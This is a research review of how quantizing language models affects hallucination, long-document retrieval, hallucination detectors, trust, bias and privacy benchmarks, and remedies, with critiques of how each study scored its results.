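Lee and colleagues provide some less formal evidence of hallucination. After finding that quantized models scored lower in science and technology on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, they read the models' replies. The models had often made incorrect statements or justified their answers at excessive length. GPT-4's grading was too unreliable to measure the effect, since it marked some correct science answers as wrong and at least one wrong reasoning answer as correct.

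### Answers about long documents

When a user supplies a source text, a wrong answer means the model failed to follow it. Mekala and colleagues tested this with retrieval tasks in which the model had to reproduce a piece of information exactly, such as the value attached to a key, from a passage of about 8,000, 64,000 or 128,000 tokens. A multilingual version covered 26 languages and included passages without the requested item, where the model had to report that it was missing.

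With 8,000 tokens in English, every quantized version did about as well as the original. Beyond that, the 8-bit copies lost less than 5 points on average, while the 4-bit copies got worse as the passage grew, with average losses of up to 23 points at 128,000 tokens. The losses at the two longer lengths also varied greatly between models:

- Under NF4, the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 30.7 points in English, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 29.7 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 15.7.
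- Under 4-bit GPTQ, the small Llama lost 21.2 points and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 10.3.
- On the multilingual version, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 59 points under NF4, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen gained 0.6.

The last pair is the most striking because the two models are almost the same size and used the same format. A 59-point loss in one model adds nearly 12 points to the average loss across five models, so it may explain much of the finding that NF4 does more damage in other languages (a 14-point loss in widely used ones) than in English, where the 4-bit methods lost between 2.1 and 4.6 points. Someone choosing a quantized copy for long documents would learn more from testing it than from the average for its format.

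Some of these errors are not hallucinations in the ordinary sense. The scoring requires an exact match, so a correct value in the wrong format counts as an error, and Ferdous's small 4-bit model shows that rounding can make a model follow the required format less reliably. The multilingual averages also combine passages that contain the item with passages that don't, so a model loses the same marks for reporting that a present item is missing as for making up a value for an absent one.

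In a harder task, the models judged claims about whole novels. Each of the 723 pairs contained a true claim and a similar false one, and a model had to label both correctly. Guessing gets 25% of pairs right and the unquantized models got only around 30%, so the small average drops in accuracy after quantization are hard to interpret.

Mekala and colleagues suggest that the losses grow with length because of rounding in the numbers that encode each token's position. This can't fully explain the losses in the 4-bit copies, which round only the weights and compute the position numbers at 16 bits, as the originals do. The attention mechanism also has to pick out one short stretch from more tokens as length grows, so a given error in the query and key weights may be more likely to direct it to the wrong place. Comparing passages of the same length with different numbers of similar-looking items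 would help to test this.

The 8-bit results also depended on the quantization recipe. Mekala and colleagues' first 8-bit GPTQ copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama was noticeably worse than the original. They restored its accuracy by switching to the SmoothQuant-based recipe that Kurtić and colleagues had used for the same model.

### Recognizing a hallucinated answer

Lee and colleagues tested 12 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and found that a quantized model generally beats a smaller one at full precision. The two exceptions they list are instruction following and "hallucination detection", their label for the MC2 score on TruthfulQA, which does not test whether a model can spot hallucinations.

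The TruthfulQA exception comes from one pair of models. The table compares each full-precision Llama model with a 4-bit version of the next larger model in the same generation.

| Smaller model, 16-bit | MC2 | Larger model, 4-bit | MC2, GPTQ | MC2, AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.32 | Llama 2 13B | 41.74 | 43.64 |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.95 | Llama 2 70B | 51.13 | 52.75 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.82 | Llama 3.2 3B | 49.52 | 49.03 |
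| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.03 | Llama 3.1 70B | 58.74 to 59.37 | 59.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.85 | Llama 3.1 405B | 64.80 | 64.25 |

The larger model scores higher in four of the five rows. It scores lower in the first, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that quantization can compromise a model's alignment. But the 13-billion-parameter model already scored lower than the 7-billion-parameter one at full precision (43.95 against 45.32), and AWQ reduced its score by only another 0.31 points.

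TruthfulQA scores were among those that quantization reduced least in small models. Under 4-bit GPTQ, the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 25.3 points on school mathematics problems and 16.5 on HellaSwag, but only 1.9 on TruthfulQA.

HaluEval comes closer to testing recognition, but the direction of Abbas and colleagues' results on it depended on the scoring rule. These studies therefore provide no solid evidence that quantized models are worse at recognizing hallucinated answers, or that they are equally good at it.

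### Whether errors build up in long replies

Each changed token affects everything after it, so a quantized model's reply soon diverges from the original's. Suppose the quantized model would choose a different token from the original at 1% of positions, given the same preceding text. If these changes were independent, a 100-token reply would be identical to the original's 37% of the time, and a 650-token reply about one time in 700.

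Most of these differences are harmless, such as "large" for "big", but a changed fact can cause further errors. If the model gives the wrong year of birth in a biography, it may use that year to calculate the person's age at every later event.

Such a process does not necessarily widen the gap between a quantized model and its original. Suppose 10% of the original's claims are false when they follow a true claim, and 40% when they follow a false one. If the opening is treated as a true claim, 10% of first claims and 13% of second claims are false, and the share levels off at about 14.3%. If rounding raises the 10% to 12% and leaves the 40% unchanged, the quantized model's share rises from 12% to 15.4% and levels off at 16.7%. Errors build up in both models, but the gap widens only from 2.0 points to 2.4. If rounding also raised the 40% to 50%, the quantized model would level off at 19.4%,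 and the gap would reach about 5 points. The gap in long replies therefore depends mostly on whether quantization makes a model more likely to follow one false claim with another.

Comparing the share of false claims early and late in the same replies, for a quantized model and its original, could settle whether errors build up. None of the experiments described above makes this comparison. Mekala and colleagues gave each biography a single factuality score and kept all outputs below 650 tokens, because automated judges are unreliable on longer texts. In their story-writing test, quantization made smaller models' stories less coherent. The coherence score fell by 6.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and rose by 0.7% for the 72-billion-parameter one. A build-up of errors could explain the drop, but so could sentences that were slightly worse from the start.

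Lee and colleagues found that losses became more noticeable in the second turn of a conversation, which also suggests that errors may accumulate, but the second question in MT-Bench is a follow-up and may simply be harder. The clearest case of accumulation, the incoherent 2-bit Polish model, came from a software fault rather than ordinary rounding.

### Detectors on quantized models

Quantized models still hallucinate, so it matters whether software can detect their hallucinations. One approach uses probes that read the model's activations. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* compared such probes with attention entropy and sampling methods on three NF4 models. Attention entropy measures how widely the last token of an answer spreads its attention over the earlier text. Sampling methods run the same question through the model several times and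 measure how much the answers vary. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the three models.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Attention entropy | Sampling methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904 to 0.915 | 0.489 to 0.603 | 0.433 to 0.541 |
| HaluEval, with a background passage | 0.997 to 0.998 | 0.866 to 0.941 | 0.439 to 0.529 |
| FEVER, claims checked against Wikipedia | 0.921 to 0.960 | 0.580 to 0.686 | 0.425 to 0.527 |
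| Simple made-up facts, such as capitals | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.639 to 0.774 | 0.489 to 0.528 |

The sampling methods did badly because of the test's design. In most of the datasets, each question appears once with a true answer and once with a false one, but the sampling methods use only the question. They give both versions about the same score, so their AUROC has to be near 0.5 no matter how well they would work on answers the model wrote itself.

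The design also favors the probe, which sees the answer it has to judge. A GPT-style model wrote HaluEval's false answers, so the probe could partly be learning their wording or length. The study trained and tested each probe on the same dataset of 400 items and reports the result from the best of about 30 layers, though it estimates that fixing one layer in advance would lower the score by no more than 0.02. In ordinary use, the model would write the false answers itself, and the questions would not all come from one dataset. The results show that a probe trained on a 4-bit model's activations can work on 4-bit activations, but not whether a probe trained on the original model would still work after quantization.

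Attention entropy did well only on HaluEval, the one dataset that includes a source passage. The study attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. Attention entropy needs no extra runs of the model, so it could be useful for detecting departures from a source, but a difference in length between the true and false answers might also explain the result.

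#### Semantic entropy at 16, 8 and 4 bits

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested sampling methods on answers that the models wrote themselves, which is the fairer setting for them. Their method builds on semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning rather than in wording. The software asks the model a question ten times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and adds up the probabilities within each group. If p_j is the share of the total probability in group j,

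semantic entropy = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

In their example, a model answers the question "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" with Saudi Arabia five times, and with Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq once each. The Saudi Arabia answers together have 89% of the probability. The entropy over the groups is 0.22 (base 10), compared with 0.85 if each of the ten answers counts separately. High entropy over the groups means the model gives conflicting answers, which suggests it is making them up.

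Vipulanandan and colleagues replace this formula with a related one, −log Σ_j p_j². Before applying it, they use mathematics from quantum physics to estimate how sensitive each answer's probability is to small changes. They then shift the sensitive probabilities towards greater uncertainty and leave the stable ones nearly unchanged.

The 116 experiments covered models with 1 to 13 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits, with questions from three factual datasets and one dataset of mathematical word problems. The proposed method did as well as or better than the alternatives at every bit width, and the ranking of the detectors stayed largely the same. The paper also reports that quantization slightly lowered the AUROCs themselves. Its main evidence is win rates, the share of experiments in which one detector beats another, which don't measure the size of that loss. If every detector's AUROC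 fell from 0.85 to 0.75, all the win rates would stay the same.

Semantic entropy may catch the errors that rounding adds, because those errors mostly occur where two answers were nearly tied, and a model in that position tends to give both answers when asked ten times. It misses popular misconceptions that the model repeats every time, since ten identical false answers have an entropy of zero at any bit width. A low score is therefore no evidence that the answer is true.

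## How truthfulness, fairness, privacy and toxicity change at the same bit width

The same quantization can lower a model's score on one property and raise it on another. This is partly because the tests treat refusals and "I don't know" answers very differently, and quantization often changes how readily a model answers.

### Eight dimensions and what their scores reward

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, made the first broad comparison. They took three models with 13 billion parameters (Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna) and compressed them in five ways: with GPTQ and AWQ, at up to three bit widths each, and with three pruning methods that set half the weights to zero. They then ran DecodingTrust, a benchmark that scores eight dimensions from 0 to 100:

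- **Stereotype:** whether the model disagrees with biased statements, for example about immigrants.
- **Toxicity:** how abusive its replies to provocative prompts are, as rated by a separate program.
- **Privacy:** whether it reveals email addresses from its training text or personal details from the conversation, and whether it recognizes private topics.
- **Fairness:** whether its predictions of people's income depend on their sex.
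- **Ethics:** whether it recognizes immoral actions, even when the prompt makes excuses for them.
- **Adversarial robustness:** whether it still classifies a text correctly after someone has changed words to mislead it.
- **Out-of-distribution robustness:** whether it copes with unusual writing styles and recent events.
- **Robustness to adversarial demonstrations:** whether misleading worked examples in the prompt throw it off.

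The list does not include truthfulness. In most of these tests, a model can decline to answer. The table shows how a refusal affects each score and includes tests of truthfulness and social bias for comparison.

| Test | A refusal or "unknown" counts as |
|---|---|
| Short factual questions | Wrong |
| TruthfulQA, truth of written answers | True |
| TruthfulQA, informativeness | Uninformative |
| Toxicity | A reply that is unlikely to be toxic |
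| Privacy | No leak |
| Ethics | Recognizing the immoral action |
| Fairness | A prediction of "no" |
| Adversarial robustness | Wrong |
| Bias questions that the passage leaves open | Right |
| Bias questions that the passage answers | Wrong |

If quantization makes a model decline more prompts without affecting its knowledge, its factual recall and robustness scores fall, while its toxicity, privacy and ethics scores tend to rise. If quantization makes the model decline fewer prompts, these scores move the other way.

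The fairness score can improve in this way without any change in how the model judges people. Suppose a model predicts a high income for 60% of high-earning men and 40% of high-earning women, and for 20% of the other men and 10% of the other women. The equalized odds difference, which Hong and colleagues use to measure unfairness, is the larger of the two gaps between men and women, here 0.20. If a quantized copy declines to answer half the questions in every group, the four rates halve to 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The measure then drops to 0.10, even though the copy misses more of the high earners.

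### Results at 8, 4 and 3 bits

At 8 bits, no score fell by as much as 3 points. For lower bit widths, Hong and colleagues focused on the chat version of Llama 2 and made each copy three times, using different sample text each time. The table shows the largest average loss in any of the eight dimensions and the copies' scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded out of 10.

| Version of Llama 2 13B Chat | Largest loss in a trust dimension | MT-Bench |
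|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | | 7.00 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | Under 3 points | 6.85 |
| AWQ, 8-bit | Under 3 points | 6.99 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | Under 5 points | 6.55 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | Under 5 points | 6.73 |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | About 50 points (toxicity) | 2.89 |
| AWQ, 3-bit | About 10 points (fairness) | 6.42 |

MMLU scores gave little indication of the damage at 3 bits. The GPTQ copy lost about 8 points and the AWQ copy about 3.

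The GPTQ copy's toxicity score fell sharply because it refused far less often. It responded to about 80% of the toxicity prompts, compared with 10 to 60% for the versions with more bits, despite instructions to avoid toxic content. It also lost about 30 points on out-of-distribution robustness, partly because it wrote "neg", "pos" or nothing instead of the requested "negative" or "positive".

Hong and colleagues guessed that both failures came from losing the ability to follow instructions, and ran MT-Bench to check. The results fit the guess but don't prove it. The 3-bit AWQ copy had neither failure and kept most of its MT-Bench score, but MT-Bench also measures knowledge and reasoning, and a badly damaged model would lose points on those too. There is little sign that models lose the ability to follow instructions at 8 bits. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Quantization Strategies for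 Large Language Models* (2024), the 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model fully satisfied 40% of a set of instructions at 16 bits and 41% under LLM.int8().

#### Why ethics and fairness scores rose

At 4 bits, the ethics score improved from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ and to 62.8 with AWQ, and the fairness score improved by more than 5 points with GPTQ.

The clearest improvement in ethics came on prompts that excuse an immoral action with a sentence such as "But it was accidental." The score depends on how often the model wrongly accepts the action, and a refusal counts as recognizing that the action is wrong. More refusals don't explain the improvement, because the 4-bit GPTQ model refused less often than the original. Hong and colleagues conclude that moderate quantization may bring out moral knowledge the original fails to use, but this is a guess supported by one example reply. The quantized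 model could also have improved on these prompts by becoming more likely to call any action wrong, which could be tested by checking how often it condemns harmless actions. Scores on the standard ethics questions without worked examples got worse as the bit width fell, which gives some reason to doubt Hong and colleagues' explanation.

At 8 bits, the GPTQ copy scored better on fairness than the original, which Hong and colleagues attribute to its refusing more than half of the income questions. At 4 bits, the copy also became fairer, but it didn't refuse more questions than the original, and nobody has explained the improvement.

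On fairness, ethics and adversarial demonstrations, the 4-bit GPTQ results also varied by more than 5 points depending on which of the three sets of sample text was used. The 22-point gain in ethics is too large to come from this variation, but a fairness gain of a little over 5 points might. At 3 bits, the variation reached 15 points.

### Truthfulness beside the other dimensions

Because DecodingTrust leaves out truthfulness, comparing it with the other dimensions requires combining separate studies. Fu and colleagues ran TruthfulQA on Llama 2 13B Chat, which Hong and colleagues tested on DecodingTrust. At 4 bits, GPTQ lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA's single-answer questions more than AWQ did, and it also raised the model's ethics score more. The two studies used different quantized files, because Hong and colleagues made their own.

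According to the summary of *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) in *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026), Llama 2 chat models hallucinated about as often at 8 bits as at full precision but noticeably more at 4 bits, in fields that included biomedicine and finance. If that holds for the 13-billion-parameter model, the claim that "4 bits keeps trustworthiness intact" is true of the eight dimensions that DecodingTrust measures but not of factual accuracy.

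#### A composite score can hide a loss

One benchmark does measure truthfulness and another dimension together. Yang, He and colleagues (2024), in *LLMCBench*, use TruthfulQA for truthfulness and AdvGLUE, a set of deliberately misleading classification questions, for robustness. They divide the compressed model's accuracy on each test by the original's, which gives a ratio t for truthfulness and r for robustness, and combine them:

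score = 100 × √((r² + t²) / 2)

A quantized copy can lose accuracy on one test and still score above 100, the score meant to indicate that nothing was lost. For example, a copy that keeps 80% of the original's accuracy on TruthfulQA and reaches 120% of the original's on AdvGLUE scores 100 × √((0.64 + 1.44) / 2), or about 102. Yang and colleagues chose this kind of average to stop outliers from skewing the result, but squaring gives the larger ratio more weight, so a gain on one test more than makes up for an equal loss on the other.

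All the 8-bit methods that Yang and colleagues compared had composite scores over 95. A quantized model with unchanged robustness would still score 95 after losing about a tenth of its TruthfulQA accuracy. Yang and colleagues conclude that methods that round activations as well as weights are more trustworthy than GPTQ and AWQ, but the composite score doesn't separate gains in truthfulness from gains in robustness.

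Another result raises doubts about the score. A method that removed half of each model's structure scored 94.09, even though it lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU from 61.4% to 29.9%, where guessing gives 25%. This is probably because AdvGLUE questions have only two or three possible answers, so even a heavily damaged model keeps much of its score there.

#### Small models

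Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, ran a different benchmark, TrustLLM, on 4-bit versions of Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, but they used only its tests of ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. For models with 1.5 billion parameters or more, they report a loss of less than 2% in the average of the four scores, though the separate scores change much more.

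| Model and version | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 16-bit | 82.9 | 60.2 | 66.4 | 43.3 | 63.2 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 81.3 | 56.6 | 58.8 | 56.5 | 63.3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 81.9 | 57.5 | 67.2 | 59.5 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 16-bit | 77.5 | 40.9 | 69.4 | 71.8 | 64.9 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 73.8 | 39.0 | 68.6 | 71.9 | 63.3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 78.6 | 40.4 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 63.9 |
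| Qwen2.5 7B, 16-bit | 83.8 | 41.5 | 67.1 | 28.3 | 55.2 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 83.8 | 39.0 | 67.7 | 28.7 | 54.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 83.9 | 40.2 | 68.1 | 29.2 | 55.3 |

The AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B has almost exactly the same average score as the original. It lost 7.6 points on robustness and 3.6 on privacy, but a 13-point gain in fairness offset both losses in the average.

Fairness is the least stable score in the table and probably the hardest to interpret. At 16 bits, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen scores 43 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter one, a far bigger difference than quantization makes anywhere in the table. In the same study, a pruned copy of Llama 3.1 8B doubled its fairness score from 36.0 to 72.0, even though pruning had clearly damaged it: its ethics score fell by 22 points and its robustness score by 24. One part of the fairness test asks models to state preferences,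 and a model that fails to state any may score well on it. Lin and colleagues don't report refusals, so this explanation is a guess.

Lin and colleagues recommend GPTQ over AWQ as more reliable. GPTQ had the higher average in five of the six models but stayed closer to the original in only three, so "more reliable" here means higher-scoring, not more faithful to the original. Hong and colleagues instead found AWQ steadier. The results differ most at 3 bits, where GPTQ copies of two Qwen2.5 models lost at most 1.6 points on the four-dimension average, compared with the collapse of Llama 2 13B Chat. The studies used different models, sample text and benchmarks, and Lin and colleagues didn't test toxicity, where the largest loss had occurred, so this evidence doesn't show that either method is safer in general.

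### Social bias and the willingness to answer "unknown"

Rath and Maliakkal did the most detailed study of how bias changes with bit width, using BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups. A typical question describes an older and a younger man in a phone shop and asks which one struggled with the new phone. The model can choose the older man, the younger man or "cannot be determined". In the ambiguous version, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so "cannot be determined" is right. The other version adds a sentence that gives the answer.

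Rath and Maliakkal used 12,148 questions, all ambiguous, about age, gender identity, race, religion and social class. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. Each version answered every question five times with some randomness, giving 911,100 answers in total.

Averaged over the models, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% at 16 bits to 63.1% at 3 bits, and the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. The remaining answers must have named the group the stereotype does not point to.

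| Answer | 16-bit | 3-bit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown (correct) | 76.4% | 63.1% | −13.3 points |
| Stereotyped group | 17.5% | 24.2% | +6.7 points |
| Other group (the remainder) | 6.1% | 12.7% | +6.6 points |

Rath and Maliakkal explain the rise in stereotyped answers by saying that rounding damages the model's later training to withhold judgement, so the model returns to associations it learned from its original training text. The remainder in the table doesn't fit this explanation well. If the models were returning to stereotypes, most of the lost "unknown" answers should have become stereotyped ones, but they split almost evenly between stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers. Among answers that name a group, the stereotyped share fell from 74% to 66%.

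The usual bias score for ambiguous BBQ questions is the share of answers naming the stereotyped group minus the share naming the other group. The 16-bit models score 11.4 points and the 3-bit models 11.5, so a study using this score would report that rounding to 3 bits has no effect on bias. But the 3-bit models give a stereotyped answer to about one question in four, compared with about one in six for the 16-bit models. The score hardly changes because the share of answers naming the other group rises by almost as much.

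Rounding should produce an even split if it makes the models' choices more random or shifts their preference between answer letters. The models had to reply with a single letter, and in Abbas and colleagues' tests, 4-bit rounding changed how often each of the eight small models chose the first option. If the position of "cannot be determined" varies between questions, a shift towards one letter would move answers from that option to both groups. Rath and Maliakkal tested neither possibility. Including the answerable questions would also have helped, since a model that can no longer tell when information is missing should behave differently on them from one that merely avoids the "unknown" option.

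#### New stereotyped answers

They also identified the questions on which the 16-bit model never gave the stereotyped answer in five attempts, and counted those on which the quantized copy gave it at least once.

| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

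Because the questions were selected for having no stereotyped answers, the number of such answers could only go up, and random sampling alone could produce some of the increase. Sampling can't explain most of it, because the 8-bit copies were tested on questions selected the same way and changed on fewer than 1% of them. The changes at 3 bits were also consistent. On average, a question that changed drew the stereotyped answer in about nine attempts out of ten, calculated by dividing the average rate of stereotyped answers on all these questions by the share that changed.

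On questions where the 16-bit model already gave stereotyped answers, the rate of stereotyped answers moved in the opposite direction, falling from 0.958 to 0.706 at 3 bits. Rath and Maliakkal separately analyze questions with at least one stereotyped answer at 16 bits, and present the average effect size of 0.742 (Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions) as evidence that compression amplifies existing bias. But a fall from 0.958 to 0.706 gives an h of 0.73, so the large effect is most likely a decrease in stereotyped answers. Rounding seems to have disturbed the models' original answers, whether stereotyped or not. There were more new stereotyped answers overall because the models started with many more unbiased answers that could change.

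Perplexity, the usual check on a quantized copy, doesn't predict these changes. At 3 bits, perplexity rose by 27.5% for Qwen and only 10.2% for Mistral, but 6.0% of Qwen's previously unbiased answers changed, compared with 17.7% of Mistral's. At 4 bits, the study's abstract reports a rise in perplexity of under 3% for all three models, but its table gives 2.8% for Mistral, 4.0% for Qwen and 10.5% for Phi.

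#### Scores that improve when a model abstains or breaks down

Other studies show how a bias score can stay flat or improve for the wrong reasons. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) uses a multilingual edition of BBQ and reports accuracy on both kinds of question. One set of results for Gemma 7B shows the problem:

| Version of Gemma 7B | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, answerable | Bias score, ambiguous |
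|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 31.3% | 67.9% | −0.004 |
| AWQ | 34.3% | 63.3% | 0.000 |
| GPTQ | 29.6% | 63.6% | 0.000 |
| SmoothQuant | 9.2% | 21.0% | 0.000 |

The SmoothQuant copy has a perfect bias score, but its accuracy is far below the 33% expected from guessing among three options, which suggests that many of its replies didn't contain a valid answer. The AWQ copy gained 3 points on ambiguous questions and lost nearly 5 on answerable ones, as would happen if it chose "unknown" more often on both. This would look like an improvement in a study that used only ambiguous questions.

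Opposite changes between groups can also cancel out in an overall score. Wu and colleagues ran WinoBias on the same compressed models they tested for factual recall. In WinoBias, a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about people in different occupations. With OmniQuant at 3 bits, preference for the stereotyped reading rose by about 6 points for male examples and fell by about 4 for female ones, while the overall score barely changed. On BBQ, the overall changes ranged from a 5-point decrease to a 4-point increase, and most were decreases. The contrast with Rath and Maliakkal's 3-bit results probably arises because Wu and colleagues compared the model's scores for the stereotyped answer and a reference answer instead of counting the answers it gave.

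Results on bias questions give some support to the idea that the original model's uncertainty determines which answers change. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) compares original models with several quantized copies, including 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen models. According to Rath and Maliakkal's summary, it finds across 10 models and 13 bias benchmarks that many answers change without showing up in overall scores, and that uncertainty drives the changes. This matches the evidence on margins from ordinary multiple-choice tests.

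The effect of compression also depends on the form of the harm. Rath and Maliakkal cite *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) as finding that moderate quantization largely preserves a model's bias, whereas pruning can reduce toxic output while worsening the treatment of particular groups. They attribute the reduction in toxic output to a general decline in text quality. In Hong and colleagues' stereotype test, the chat model mostly refused when a malicious instruction told it to be offensive, and quantization changed this little. Under an ordinary instruction to be helpful, both the GPTQ and AWQ copies agreed with biased statements more often than the original did.

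### Privacy and blurred memory

A model can reveal private information it has memorized. It stores an email address from the training text in its weights in much the same way as the founding year of a museum, so rounding the weights could make both harder to recall. That would lower the model's score on a recall test but improve its score on a privacy test.

To reproduce a private string, a model must get every token right. If rounding changed each token of a 20-token password with a probability of 3%, independently, the quantized model would still reproduce the whole password 54% of the time. As with facts, rounding should remove weakly memorized strings first and mostly preserve those that appeared many times in the training text.

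#### Membership inference on code models

Haque, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea in *How Quantization Impacts Privacy Risk on LLMs for Code?*, which measured membership inference, or guessing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A model usually predicts text from its training data better than other text, so an attacker can use its prediction error as a clue. The study used AUROC to measure how well four such attacks separated 1,000 texts in the training data from 1,000 outside it. The main experiment used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, at full precision and in the 8-bit and 4-bit formats of bitsandbytes.

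At 8 bits, the attacks worked almost exactly as well as before. On the smallest model, for example, one attack's AUROC went from 0.6491 to 0.6480. Haque and colleagues call the reduction in privacy risk significant, but it is significant only in the statistical sense. At 4 bits, the largest fall in AUROC was from 0.671 to 0.604, on the 410-million-parameter model. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so that attack lost about 40% of its advantage over guessing.

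That result came from an attack that compares the model's prediction error with that of a separate reference model. Rounding changes only the first model's errors, so the comparison may have become noisier without any loss of memorized text, though nobody has tested this. The strongest attack, which divides the model's error by the compressed size of the text, lost only about 1.1% of its AUROC on average at 4 bits. An attacker would choose this one, so the practical gain in privacy is small.

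Haque and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.935 between how well the models complete code and how exposed they are to the attack, and interpret it as a trade-off. The correlation was 0.996 among the unquantized models alone, so most of the overall correlation reflects model size: larger models write better code and also memorize more. Quantization was a poor way to reduce a single model's exposure. At 4 bits, the 70-million-parameter model lost 6.6% of its code-completion score but only 1.6% of its exposure.

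#### Leaks from training text and from conversations

Membership inference only shows whether a text was in the training data. Hong and colleagues tested for leaks by asking Llama 2 13B Chat for email addresses from a collection of company emails that may have been in its training text. In most settings, quantized copies withheld the addresses about as well as the original, with no clear sign that quantization reduced leaks by weakening the model's memory of its training text.

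The larger effects appeared when the private details were in the conversation, as when a user supplies somebody's phone number and another prompt later asks for it. The model can copy the number from the conversation without recalling anything from its weights, and it protects privacy by refusing. With AWQ at low bit widths, leaks of personal details rose by about 10%, while the model got better at recognizing which words and events are private. GPTQ had the opposite effect on both. Models quantized with GPTQ refused requests for personal details more often and so leaked fewer, but they refused less often in the test of private topics and so leaked more.

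Lin and colleagues scored privacy with TrustLLM tests, which measure whether a model agrees with statements about how people should use private information and how it responds to scenarios involving privacy. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B that scores 3.6 points lower on these tests may handle such questions less carefully, but the score doesn't show whether the copy has lost any memorized private data.

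Researchers could test directly whether quantization weakens a model's memory of its training text by giving the model and its quantized copies the beginnings of passwords or addresses known to be in that text and counting how many each completes. Testing at 3 and 2 bits would be most informative, because Migdał found that factual recall also dropped visibly only below 4 bits, and Haque and colleagues did not test below 4.

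## Ways to recover truthfulness and calibration

Developers can recover some of a model's lost truthfulness and calibration during quantization, afterward, or through further training. They can also give the model documents that supply missing facts.

| Remedy | What it changes | Failures it could address |
|---|---|---|
| More bits for sensitive layers | Size of the rounding errors | Lost facts, some miscalibration |
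| Smaller weight groups | Size of the rounding errors | Lost facts, some miscalibration |
| Better-chosen sample text | Which errors the quantizer avoids | Lost facts, some miscalibration |
| Temperature scaling | Confidence, but not the answers | Miscalibration |
| Soft-prompt tuning | Extra input before the question | Miscalibration |
| DoLa | How the model picks each token | Invention, perhaps misconceptions |
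| Voting between copies | Which copy's answer counts | Answers that one copy got wrong |
| Quantization-aware training | The weights themselves | Any damage that rounding caused |
| Retrieval | The text the model reads | Lost facts, invention |

Several of these remedies also improve full-precision models, so a fair comparison applies the remedy to both the 4-bit model and the full-precision original. A 4-bit model with the remedy can beat the original without it, even if the remedy helps the original more and the gap between them widens when both receive it.

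Quantizing to 4 bits often reduces truthfulness only slightly, so there is little to recover. Ning and colleagues report MC1 scores on TruthfulQA for Qwen2.5 7B of 47.4% at 16 bits, 46.9% with GPTQ, 46.6% with bitsandbytes and 44.8% with AWQ. Each score has a standard error of about 1.75 points. Reversing the whole GPTQ loss would add half a point, which is hard to detect with 817 questions.

### More bits for sensitive layers

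Rounding damages some layers more than others, so a quantizer can take bits from the robust layers and give them to the sensitive ones. LLM-MQ, described in the survey *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), stores each layer's weights at 2, 3 or 4 bits. It uses gradients to estimate how much each bit width would raise the model's prediction error in each layer, then picks the combination that fits the memory budget with the smallest estimated total increase.

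Suppose a model has two layers of equal size and a budget of 3 bits per weight on average.

| Layer | Rise in error at 2 bits | At 3 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Giving both layers 3 bits costs 0.34. Giving A 4 bits and B 2 bits takes the same memory and costs 0.15.

*MixQuant* (2026) compares several rules for dividing bits at equal memory. With a 3 GB budget, its own rule averaged 61.7% accuracy with AWQ, against 58.9% for the best of the others, and 61.5% against 57.8% with GPTQ. At the tightest budget, its advantage with AWQ grew to 7.1 points. The GPTQ copy's accuracy on MMLU's social science questions rose from 60.6% to 66.7%. Many of those questions depend on stored facts, so this is indirect evidence that a better division of bits preserves knowledge.

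The closest direct evidence comes from an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which storing two early layers at 8 bits recovered two thirds of the facts Llama had lost, though the experiment probably overstated the benefit. They also found that rounding the feed-forward layers did the most damage. These layers hold most of a Llama model's weights, so protecting all of them would give up most of the memory that quantization saves.

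### Smaller weight groups

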